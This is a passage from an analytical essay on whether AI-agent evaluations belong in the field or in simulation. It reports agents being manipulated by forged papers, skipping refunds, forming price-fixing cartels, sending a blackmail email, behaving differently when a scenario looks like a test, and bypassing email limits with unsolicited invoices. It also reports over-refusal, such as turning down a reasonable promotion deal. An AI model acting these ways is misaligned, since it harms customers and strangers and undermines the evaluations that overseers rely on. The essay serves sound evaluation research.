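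After a week Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager. It refused price cuts for a while. Then the investigative reporter came back with forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's powers. The two agents discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything was free again.

This reporter showed most of the traits of a real counterparty. She learned, persisted and returned with a different approach when the shop got a new manager. A simulated customer limited to 20 messages would have run out long before the first success, and a new one for each version would have had no experience of earlier versions to learn from.

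Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have broken down because its context window filled up. That's possible, but more people were also trying to fool it by then, and some were very good at it. Experimenters could help separate these explanations with a deployment fork, in which they show the forged papers to the agent with its full history and to a fresh copy with only its instructions and the current state of the shop. If both accept the papers equally often, the full context didn't cause the mistake.

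### Employees who treat the shop as a game

It's debatable whether any of these people were customers. Anthropic says its employees are "not entirely typical customers", since they began trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

The customers did buy things, including a branded stress ball that made Anthropic's list of bestsellers, and they presumably wanted the snacks. Nobody told them which tricks to try, so they were much freer than paid participants following an assignment. But they knew that the shop was an experiment and that its losses would fall on their employer or its partner. In the newsroom, forging board minutes to get free snacks made a good story, but doing the same to a corner shop would risk embarrassment and possibly a criminal charge.

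It seems best to treat people who know the purpose of the exercise but choose their own actions as a third kind of counterparty. Their successes are good evidence that an agent *can* fail in a certain way, but poor evidence of how often it would fail in an ordinary shop, where most people only want to buy a drink.

Colleagues may make attacks look more common than they are while leaving out the ones that are hardest to notice. Colleagues who trick the agent for amusement like to show off, so they do it in a shared channel where the operators can see. A real fraudster has money to gain and reason to keep quiet, and may prefer many small thefts to one free PlayStation.

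### The café's customers

Members of the public rank highest in the table, but an AI-run café that has been in the newspapers doesn't attract a typical cross-section of the public. Petersson describes a customer in Stockholm who asked for a 99% discount. The Gemini agent replied, "Absolutely." Few people would try this on a human barista, so the customer was probably testing the AI, as Anthropic's employees had.

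This kind of behavior was partly why Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT, which proved much harder to manipulate. But GPT also turned down an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café in return for a free item. Petersson thought the deal was probably worth taking. A coffee costs little, though nobody knows how many of the followers live near the café.

The two requests went to different models, so they can't show which model has better judgment. Andon Labs could put both requests to both models in a fork. Including the influencer would matter, because an agent that refuses everybody would get a perfect score on a test with only hostile customers.

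Other customers made offers that a test designer would be unlikely to think of when simulating customers. PYMNTS reports that one man paid $952 for 300 redeemable codes, and that a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments fell in the café's first 14 days, they made up nearly a third of the little over $4,000 it took in during that period.

Using the real public also raises a problem of consent that the other options avoid. Willison objects that the café's suppliers and the Stockholm police never agreed to take part in an experiment. The agent sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes, and it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. This would protect them, but it would also remove some of the behavior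 a field run is meant to reveal.

### Strangers, owners and other agents

The *Agents of Chaos* study gave each agent an owner and let other researchers approach it as strangers over two weeks. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can occur, and didn't try to estimate how often. They present eleven cases, along with several attacks that the agents resisted. Since they chose the cases to represent different problems, the proportion of successes to failures means little.

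Some of the eleven cases didn't depend on a stranger's motives. In one, the model's provider cut off the agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects, which would happen in a laboratory too. In another, an agent refused to reveal an identity number in its owner's email, but forwarded the whole message, number included, when asked less directly. A laboratory could reproduce this in one conversation.

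Other cases needed at least two parties with different interests. In one, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told it a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so after hesitating and asking her to confirm, it wiped its local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. The secret was still on the mail provider's server. A laboratory could script both people's roles in advance, as long as the agent has a reason to know that the mailbox matters to someone else.

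The case that seems hardest to compress began with a real mistake by an agent, which had published a post naming six researchers without their permission. One of them complained and rejected each remedy the agent offered as too small. Under this pressure, the agent deleted names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server. A second researcher knew from a private conversation that the agent still recognized the first one's name. The agent had cleared its files but not its current context, so its assurances now looked like lies and gave the first researcher more to complain about. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. After more than an hour, its owner told it that the server belonged to it and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and the agent stayed.

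To reproduce this, a laboratory would need an agent that has wronged someone, a person who won't accept an apology, and a second person who shares information with the first. Experimenters can write the wrong into an invented backstory and let two simulated people share what they learn. Simulating a person who won't accept an apology is harder. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that simulated users are more easily satisfied than real ones, and a simulated complainant who accepts the first apology would end the episode before anything went wrong.

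Another long run probably didn't need to be long. A researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question, and they did so for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens in that time, while one run of the original vending simulation uses about 25 million. The agents must have spent most of the nine days waiting, so two agents could exchange the same amount of text in a laboratory in an afternoon.

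Shapira and colleagues designed this test after an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation with another agent. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Of four deliberate attempts to create a loop, only the last produced a lasting conversation, although the second left two programs running in the background with no end point.

### Simulated users against real ones

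Several research groups have measured how far simulated users differ from people, mostly in customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an agent has to change bookings or handle returns while following company rules. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and 451 paid people and 31 simulators played the customer in 165 tasks.

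The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more information up front, complained less and were more polite. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Stronger models weren't reliably more realistic, except within the GPT series. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made one simulator more lifelike in some respects but less lifelike overall.

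For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. That difference is larger than many of the differences between agents that people would want to measure.

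They also sorted the 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder and moderate ones look easier.

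The sorting probably explains some of this. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so the hardest group will include tasks that failed by chance and would succeed more often if rerun with anyone. The overall gap is also modest. The American participants averaged 45.2%, compared with a simulated average of 50%, which was fixed by selecting three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%.

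The reasons for failure differed more clearly. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. An engineer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never teach it to deal with a confused customer.

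All these participants had assigned goals, so neither study shows how simulators compare with people who can decide not to buy. Chen's study makes that comparison using 2,790 sales conversations between a language-model agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen stopped conversations at several points, had a simulator write the customer's next message, and had another model judge how close to buying the real and simulated customers each seemed.

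Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, the simulated messages were too keen by 0.40 steps for these customers and by 0.09 for those who paid. Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This cut the average error to about a fifth of its original size, but the difference in error between the two groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem.

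That conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulator has no information about who will pay. Suppose ten customers have had identical conversations, and five are about to buy while the other five are about to leave. The best possible simulator would write a keen message half the time and a reluctant one half the time, so its messages would be too keen on average for the customers who leave and too reluctant for those who buy. Since even a perfect simulator would show this difference between the groups, the average error is a better measure, and one added instruction reduced it a lot.

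Experimenters could also decide beforehand which simulated customers will leave, keeping the proportion realistic, and tell each one privately. They shouldn't rely on the simulated customers' default behavior. After a sales pitch, Chen's simulated customers kept considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones, which would make a pushy sales agent look much better than it is.

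Newer models don't all err on the side of cooperation. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's actual reply with simulated ones. These are the shares of replies that disputed what the assistant said or insisted on the user's position:

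| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators were more argumentative than people. When challenged, the larger Claude models argued more often, and the increase was similar to people's or somewhat larger, but they started from a much higher rate. Luna didn't react to being challenged. It mostly objected when it judged the assistant to be wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user Luna was playing.

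When the assistant's challenge was correct, Luna and real people pushed back about equally often, at 21% and 19%. When it was wrong, Luna pushed back 49% of the time and people only 24%. If customers in a shop behave similarly, many will accept a wrong bill without comment, and the error will stay in the agent's notes. A simulated customer like Luna would often correct the error on the spot, before it could slowly spread through the agent's memory, so a laboratory version of the shop could understate how often this happens outside the laboratory.

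Some results are more favorable to simulation. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. But users who look the same to a reader can still affect an agent differently. An annotator comparing two sessions at a time couldn't tell if a thousand simulated users all gave up at the same point.

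### Hostile customers on demand

The best argument for simulated customers is that experimenters can make them as hostile as they like and run them a thousand times. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporter couldn't repeat her 140 messages a hundred times against each of seven models, but a language model can do it overnight. Experimenters can also change one thing at a time, such as whether the forged papers name people the agent knows. The average politeness of simulated users matters little here, because experimenters can choose hostile ones.

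A simulated customer tries only the tactics that its author specifies or its model generates. If told to get free goods, it may invent a sad story or claim to be the boss, but it may well never propose an onion contract. Another thousand runs would give a more precise estimate of how the agent handles the sad story without showing how it handles the contract. The risk of missing such a tactic is probably greater when the customer and the agent run on the same model, since they may overlook the same things, as the shopkeeper and its manager did.

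*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) distinguishes between simulators doing things that real users rarely do and failing to do things that real users do. The paper tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap from real users, but combining simulators whose behaviors complement each other narrowed it. A laboratory would therefore do better to draw its simulated customers from several models than to run one model more often.

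Andon Labs and Anthropic have the records to measure how much of real customers' behavior simulated customers miss. They could list every distinct trick and unusual offer that people tried on the office shop, give a thousand simulated customers only a motive, such as wanting free goods or publicity for a startup, and count how many items on the list turn up. If nearly all of them did, the case for using real strangers would be much weaker. If only the discount requests did, a good result with simulated customers would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform in the next newsroom. The list would have to include harmless offers like the renamed pastry, because an agent can also fail by turning those down.

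## Real money, real consequences and whether the agent believes in them

A startup paid $317 of its own money to have a pastry named after it at the Stockholm café. A simulated startup could make the same offer in the same words and raise the agent's balance by the same amount, but no one would spend real money. People who prefer field runs often cite this difference when they say that only the field has real stakes. "Real stakes" can mean four different things, and only two of them can affect what a model does next.

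### Four senses of real stakes

Suppose a café agent pays a nonrefundable $300 deposit for a stall at a street market.

- *Actual consequences*: the café's owners have $300 less.
- *Belief*: the agent thinks the payment is real and not a move in a test.
- *Effects on everyone else*: because the money is real, the organizer reserves the stall, the bank may query the payment, and the café's operators may phone to ask what their agent has signed up for.
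- *Irreversibility*: nobody can get the deposit back and start the day again.

A model receives only text and images, so real consequences can't reach it directly, and unlike the people Levitt and List described, it has no wealth of its own to lose. Money can therefore affect it only through its beliefs or through other people. Likewise, irreversibility affects the agent only if it believes an action is final, or if other people become more careful because the action is final.

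This argument can be checked against cases where belief and reality come apart:

| | Agent thinks the setting is real | Agent thinks it is a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences are real | An ordinary field run | A real system that the agent mistakes for an exercise |
| Consequences are simulated | A convincing deployment fork | A simulated shop that the agent sees through |

If the argument is right, an agent given the same prompt should make much the same first decision in both rows of a column, but that decision may differ between columns. Later decisions can also differ between rows, because real banks and customers respond differently from simulated ones.

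Agents have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained access to third parties' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first said that the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. It later judged that their reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and that in the worst incident the model barely changed its conduct as the signs that the systems were real became clearer, until the proof was unambiguous.

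An agent may say it is in a simulation because it believes this, or because saying so lets it carry on with the task. In the second case, the stated belief is partly a result of what the agent was already inclined to do, and a more convincing laboratory might change only the excuses it gives for its actions.

### A refund for a simulated customer

Claude Fable 5 offered a similar excuse in the simulated vending business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model owed a customer a refund for a defective item and reasoned that it could skip the payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Readers can't tell from this result whether Fable would treat a real customer the same way or was only declining to pay a person who didn't exist. Petersson gives this ambiguity as a reason for moving to real businesses.

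In the same simulation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wavered over sending a $3.50 refund it had promised to a customer called Bonnie, without mentioning that she was simulated. In the reasoning Petersson showed, the model wrote that every dollar counts, that lying to her would be dishonest, that answering more of her emails would cost more than the refund, and that she would probably give up. An agent can apparently be tempted to keep a customer's money even while treating the customer as real. If the simulation was only the most convenient of several excuses for Fable, it might withhold refunds in a real shop and give a different reason.

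Experimenters could test this with a deployment fork of one of Andon Labs' real vending machines. They would send the agent the same refund request a few hundred times in the fork and a few hundred times in the ordinary simulation, then count the refunds it pays in each. The count matters more than what the agent writes about simulations. If Fable pays equally often in both, its remark about simulated customers probably had little effect on its refunds.

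Fable's other conduct doesn't fit the idea that a model loses its scruples when it doubts that its situation is real. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but set about fixing prices later in the same run. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had thought nothing in the simulation counted, fraud should have been as acceptable as price-fixing. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behavior, not on how much harm it would do. Another possibility is that training covers insurance fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

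In other simulations, Fable formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the difference may not be due to Fable's greater simulation awareness. Fable also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal, although Andon Labs found that the volume of email didn't explain the whole difference.

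### Gemini and the scenario as a puzzle

Most discussion of simulation awareness assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and Anthropic has reported some evidence of this for Claude. A Claude Opus model misbehaved less when it mentioned being in a test. It misbehaved more when researchers adjusted its internal activations to make such remarks rarer, though the adjustment may have had other effects.

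Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often doesn't follow this pattern. The team used three kinds of test:

- *Forty workplace tasks* in which the assigned goal conflicts with ethics. In one, an AI has to make a clinic's patient records complete before an audit, but some of the data is missing.
- *A number-guessing game* with unreliable hints and a limited number of guesses, in which the answer is in a file that the model can open.
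- *A blackmail scenario* in which an AI learns that the executive about to wipe it is having an affair.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved well in all three, while Gemini misbehaved more often. Another model then read Gemini's reasoning and picked out the runs in which Gemini clearly treated the scenario as contrived. Its rate of misconduct in those runs was hardly lower than its overall rate. What mattered was the kind of contrived scenario Gemini thought it was in:

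| What Gemini took the scenario for | Misconduct compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A test of its safety or ethics | Lower |
| A trap meant to provoke bad behavior | Lower |
| A puzzle or test of ability | Higher |
| A simulation or role-play | Higher |

Gemini seldom described the scenario as a trap or a simulation, so the evidence is strongest for the contrast between calling it a safety test and calling it a puzzle. Someone who thinks the aim of the guessing game is to find a clever way around the rules has a reason to open the file.

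A laboratory can overstate or understate misconduct, depending on how its scenarios look to the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it takes at face value, in none that it takes for a safety test and in 40% that it takes for a puzzle. In one laboratory, it takes 60% of runs at face value, 20% for safety tests and 20% for puzzles, so it misbehaves in 0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 11%, of runs overall. In a second laboratory, the proportions are 60%, 38% and 2%, and the overall rate is about 4%. The model recognizes 40% of runs as artificial in both laboratories. If it takes everything in a café at face value, its rate there is 5%, which is less than half the first laboratory's figure and a little above the second's. To correct a laboratory's result, researchers need to know both how often the model recognizes a test and what it thinks the test is for.

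The DeepMind team acknowledges that its evidence is a correlation. Gemini may first lean toward opening the file and then describe the game as a puzzle to justify doing so. The team considers such motivated reasoning unlikely because graders usually score what a model does, so an excuse hidden in its reasoning would gain it nothing. That is a good argument against deliberate deception, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that reasoning can be biased without any intent to deceive. Experimenters could get closer to the cause by adding a sentence that makes the same scenario look more like a puzzle or more like a safety test, then comparing how often Gemini opens the file.

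Some runs don't fit either account. In the blackmail scenario, Gemini drafted a threatening email, noted that the prompt seemed to be about AI safety, judged the draft good and sent it.

This kind of misconduct may also occur outside the laboratory, because real situations can look contrived to a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to the 99% discount at the Stockholm café, and a model inclined to see puzzles and invitations to role-play could easily have taken that request for one. The DeepMind team similarly warns that a model that readily switches to solving a puzzle may also do so in deployment.

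### How real a coding audit looks

Kissane and colleagues developed a way to measure whether attempts to make a laboratory more believable have succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and has to pick the real one. The realism score is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the audit, which would be 50% if it couldn't tell them apart at all.

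The main audits asked a coding agent to fix a bug and pass an impossible test, and told it not to change the tests. In these audits, using real prompts and codebases raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still guessed right two times in three, so it could see a difference, but this is a large gain from material that any company running agents already has.

The score is probably a harsh measure of what the agent notices, because the judge is looking for a fake and has a real transcript beside it, while an agent in the middle of a task has neither reason nor opportunity to compare. This may partly explain why Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less as realism rose. Another possible explanation, from Kissane and colleagues, is that a model changes its behavior only once it is almost certain whether it is in a test. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the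 realistic versions, but the margins of error were wide.

Real material helped much less when more was at stake. In another scenario, the agent received warnings that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real prompts and code, the realism score was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the score to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%, because the scenario itself still made the audit recognizable.

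Even when both transcripts in a pair were real, the judge tended to pick harmful requests as fake and ordinary coding as real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. For a model like Sonnet 4.5, though, high stakes alone seem to suggest a test, so moving a dramatic scenario into the field might not make the agent believe in it. Deployment forks, which Petersson says greatly reduce simulation awareness, could run into the same problem if experimenters use them to stage an emergency.

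### Three days with real money

Real stakes don't require a long run. Starting on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three models run five businesses each for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business. The models had to think of the businesses themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and contact only people who had approached them first.

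All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the results for each one, and they work out like this:

| Model | Average loss | Range of losses | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 to $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 to $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 to $311 | 1 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. This ranking is largely due to the short run. A new business pays for its website and first advertisements upfront and earns the money back later, if at all, so a three-day run includes most of the costs but few of the sales. Fable's energy-code reports for builders, which brought in $316, might have become profitable within a month or might have kept losing money. Half of Fable's total loss came from a single business that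 printed funeral programs.

The agents' conduct is more informative than their ranking. Gemini twice entered a made-up date of birth on a sign-up form, much as the app-store agent had made up a phone number. Fable refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times although the rules allowed none. None of this behavior needed a weeks-long run to appear. The field run had only five businesses per model and a handful of incidents, so a laboratory would give a much better estimate of how often each model invents a date of birth.

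The losses don't establish that real money makes models do worse, because the real and simulated tests differ in much more than their money. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra finishes the simulated year with an average of $15,514.70, but the simulated business starts with a product and a formula that supplies buyers. The real agents had to invent a product and find someone who wanted it, and all 12 sales came through Google's advertisements. Petersson gave a similar explanation for the earlier gap between the simulation and Anthropic's office shop, telling PYMNTS in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the biggest reason was that human customers could talk to the agent. The agents that handled real money also dealt with real customers, so these results can't separate the effects of the two.

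### Email limits and unsolicited invoices

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher experiment that shows how other people's defenses can affect an agent's behavior. The company gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and an email address, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Most of the agents chose to sleep for more than half of the time, in one case for more than 40 hours straight.

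The agent running on Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public code for problems and emailed free reports to the code's owners. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it paid for a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that one blocked it. It then noticed that Stripe, its payment processor, emails customers whenever a business issues an invoice, and used this to send strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". A Grok 4.5 agent also used invoices to get around an email limit, but they totaled only $81.

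In a laboratory whose simulated inbox accepts any number of messages, neither agent would have had this reason to send invoices. They might have kept sending ordinary spam, and a researcher would have recorded a different and milder problem. The invoices seem to have depended on a real company protecting its reputation, so the stakes mattered through their effect on others. The field run revealed the message limit, and researchers can now copy it. An episode needs only an inbox that stops working after a hundred messages and a payment tool that sends email. Several hundred runs could show how often each model turns to invoices and whether a higher limit makes this rarer.

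Using pretend money would have saved very little, because the seven agents spent only about $360 of the $2,100 they started with, while the company paid around $2,800 for the computing. The main burden fell on the people who received the emails, including job seekers who had posted their addresses in a public hiring thread. One of them started a discussion to ask whether anyone else was getting the same spam about three times a day.

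### Operators who step in

Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen agent when complaints arrived and voided every invoice. This was clearly right, but it means nobody knows whether the agent would have sent reminders, threatened the people who hadn't paid, or apologized. A laboratory could let the episode continue, because no stranger would receive the reminders.

Real stakes make operators cautious, and their caution changes what a field run can show. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier experiment in which an agent ran a live app for 24 hours. The company says it wasn't impressed enough to let the agent continue, so the run couldn't show drift over weeks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes "regular intervention" by staff in the company's vending machines, none of which had still made a meaningful profit. The record doesn't include any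 losses the staff prevented. The 77-hour test banned cold outreach, which protected strangers from the kind of spam that filled Bottleneck Labs' run but also limited what the test could show about how often these newer models would send it.

A field rate of misconduct can therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to the agent. An agent that would send 20 improper invoices in a month if nobody interfered will send only two if its operators stop it after the second. If the operators read the log only at the end of the month, the same agent would look ten times worse. Anyone comparing a field run with a laboratory episode has to count the opportunities the agent had and account for the times a person stepped in.

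Irreversibility makes this problem worse, because operators have more reason to step in before an action they can't undo, such as sending an email, than before one they can, such as issuing an invoice. The most harmful actions are therefore likely to be the rarest in responsible field runs. A laboratory can offer the agent such actions safely, but the shutdown audit showed that models find these scenarios the hardest to believe. Short runs with small sums of real money don't help much, since a model that handles a $49 invoice properly may not be as careful when the stakes are higher.

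### One honored market out of four

The most direct way to study real stakes would be to run the same market twice and honor the deals in only one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came close to this. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they wanted to buy. Each employee then had an agent that haggled with the others on Slack, with a budget of $100 and no human involvement until the market closed. Anthropic ran four markets at once:

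| Market | Models | Employees could watch it | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Market A, where the deals were honored, produced 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Market D had the same model, owners and goods, but a difference between A and D wouldn't measure the effect of real stakes. Anthropic told the employees which market was real only after they had rated the results, and the agents never consulted their owners during the haggling. If no agent's prompt said which market would count, the agents in A had no more reason to be careful than those in D.

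In that case, the comparison shows how much two markets differ by luck. Any later change to the market would need to have a larger effect than that to be distinguishable from luck. The four markets had 782 deals in total, and the other three averaged about 199 each, 13 more than the real one. This is weak evidence that real goods make agents more cautious, because the agents probably couldn't have known that the goods were real, and two of the other three markets also included a weaker model. A single pair of identical markets gives only a rough idea of the luck involved, and running a few more copies of D would take only computing time.

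Real stakes entered Project Deal before the haggling began, through the interviews that supplied the agents' instructions. An employee who might really have to part with a bicycle for the agreed price has a reason to think about the lowest price worth accepting. All four markets used the same interviews, so they all benefited from whatever care the owners had taken. This is an inexpensive and rather clever way to put real stakes into a laboratory, because honoring the deals in one market was enough to make the instructions in all four more realistic.

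It also means that the main result isn't weakened much by coming from markets that Anthropic didn't honor. That result comes from B and C, the only markets that assigned the models at random. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, the price was $3.64 higher on average with Opus. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Nobody handed over the bike at either price, but the seller really wanted to get rid of it in both markets.

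Project Deal had real goods and real owners, but its setup left out everything that happens after a deal. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which he found out when people met to exchange their goods. By then the agents had finished their work, so owners' reactions couldn't affect them. In a market that stayed open for months, he would have complained, the agent might have made a note to ask what he already had, and other owners might have started giving more detailed instructions.

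To measure the effect of stakes, Anthropic could repeat the experiment with two changes. It could tell a random half of the owners before their interviews that nothing will change hands, which would show how much real stakes improve the instructions. Separately, it could tell a random half of the agents that the deals are imaginary, which would show how much the agents' belief matters. It should probably not tell the remaining agents that the deals are real, because the assurance itself may well make them suspicious.

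## Feedback from an audience

The owners in Project Deal couldn't influence their agents during the haggling, but an agent that runs a blog or a radio station can get a reaction within minutes, often from people who have no dealings with it.

*Audience feedback* is any response from onlookers, such as a view count, reply, like or gift, that enters the agent's context and changes what it does next. A customer who haggles wants something specific in return, while an onlooker may only want to be amused. The distinction is less clear when a listener sends a radio station a dollar and the agent concludes that the listener is a sponsor. Audience feedback also differs from training on feedback, which changes the model itself rather than only the text it reads.

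### How a reply becomes a habit

1. The agent publishes several posts of different kinds.
2. Most of them get no reaction, but a few draw a reply or a donation.
3. The reaction enters the agent's context, usually when the agent checks its notifications.
4. The agent notes what seemed to work.
5. Its next posts resemble the ones that drew a reaction.

Sometimes a single comment can be traced from the audience to an agent's next action. In April 2026, the AI Village's agents were raising money for Doctors Without Borders, and a supporter called Minuteandone suggested the line "Tell your human to donate to MSF." The agent gemini-3-1-pro credited the advice and used the line as its next appeal in its post *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026).

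Small differences in audience response can quickly change what an agent posts. Suppose 6% of dramatic posts and 2% of plain ones draw a reaction, and the agent starts with equal numbers of each. If the mix in each new batch matches the mix of posts that drew reactions in the last one, dramatic posts make up 75% of the second batch, 90% of the third and 96% of the fourth. In a laboratory episode that ended after one batch, the share of dramatic posts would be 50%, as it would in a much longer episode with no audience.

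This assumes a large audience. In a first batch of only 20 posts, there is a 44% chance that no post draws a reaction and a 10% chance that only plain posts do, so an agent with few readers learns mostly from luck.

### Two fundraisers in the AI Village

In spring 2025, four agents spent 30 days raising money for charities of their choice, and viewers could write in their chat. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Viewers were some help, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an email address for a thank-you message and a person had to point out that it didn't exist. Viewers also got the agents to make an arcade game, watch cat videos and give math tutoring in Spanish. A skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, puts the result at $8.27 per agent per hour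 and notes that an unknown number of people had helped.

The Village repeated the exercise in 2026 with much more capable models and a similar number of hours, and the agents raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the main reason is that fewer people were excited to follow along, because viewers had been the main source of donations the first time. But a good deal else had changed:

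| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Viewers in the agents' chat | Yes | No |
| Agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 and others | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others |
| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | Agents already common at work |
| Where most of the promotion went | People | Other AI agents |
| Unsolicited messages to strangers | No special rule | Staff approval needed |
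| Total the agents were trying to beat | None | $232 by mistake, later $1,984 |

The agents' mistaken target probably explains some of the shortfall. For weeks they believed that the 2025 campaign had raised $232, and when they reached $235, they announced that they had beaten it and set a new goal of $250. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a machine-written summary, they had $300 by the time a staff member corrected them. They then built games, videos and a 29-page campaign site and raised another $210, which still left them far short of $2,000.

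The agents still got feedback after the chat was closed. Commenting from outside, Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel (it had assumed it couldn't), suggested making a game and complained that a thank-you letter generator was misleading. The agents acted on these comments quickly, but the 2026 campaign had only 17 donors. The two fundraisers are therefore better evidence that an audience brings in money than that its comments make agents better at fundraising.

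The staff could separate the two effects by letting people watch, donate and comment throughout, but passing the comments to the agents only in randomly chosen weeks. The agents would still remember earlier advice in the other weeks, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of the comments.

### Subscribers, likes and other counters

The Village's agents had some success after the chat closed. Tekofsky credits them with $200 in merchandise sales, 39 recruits for an experiment and 98 subscribers to a blog. The merchandise is a doubtful example, because Tekofsky's review also says the chat closed midway through that contest, while Binksmith says it closed in August, after the contest had finished. Viewers clearly influenced the contest while the chat was open. According to AI Digest, the agents fell for their elaborate hoax about surging squirrel stocks.

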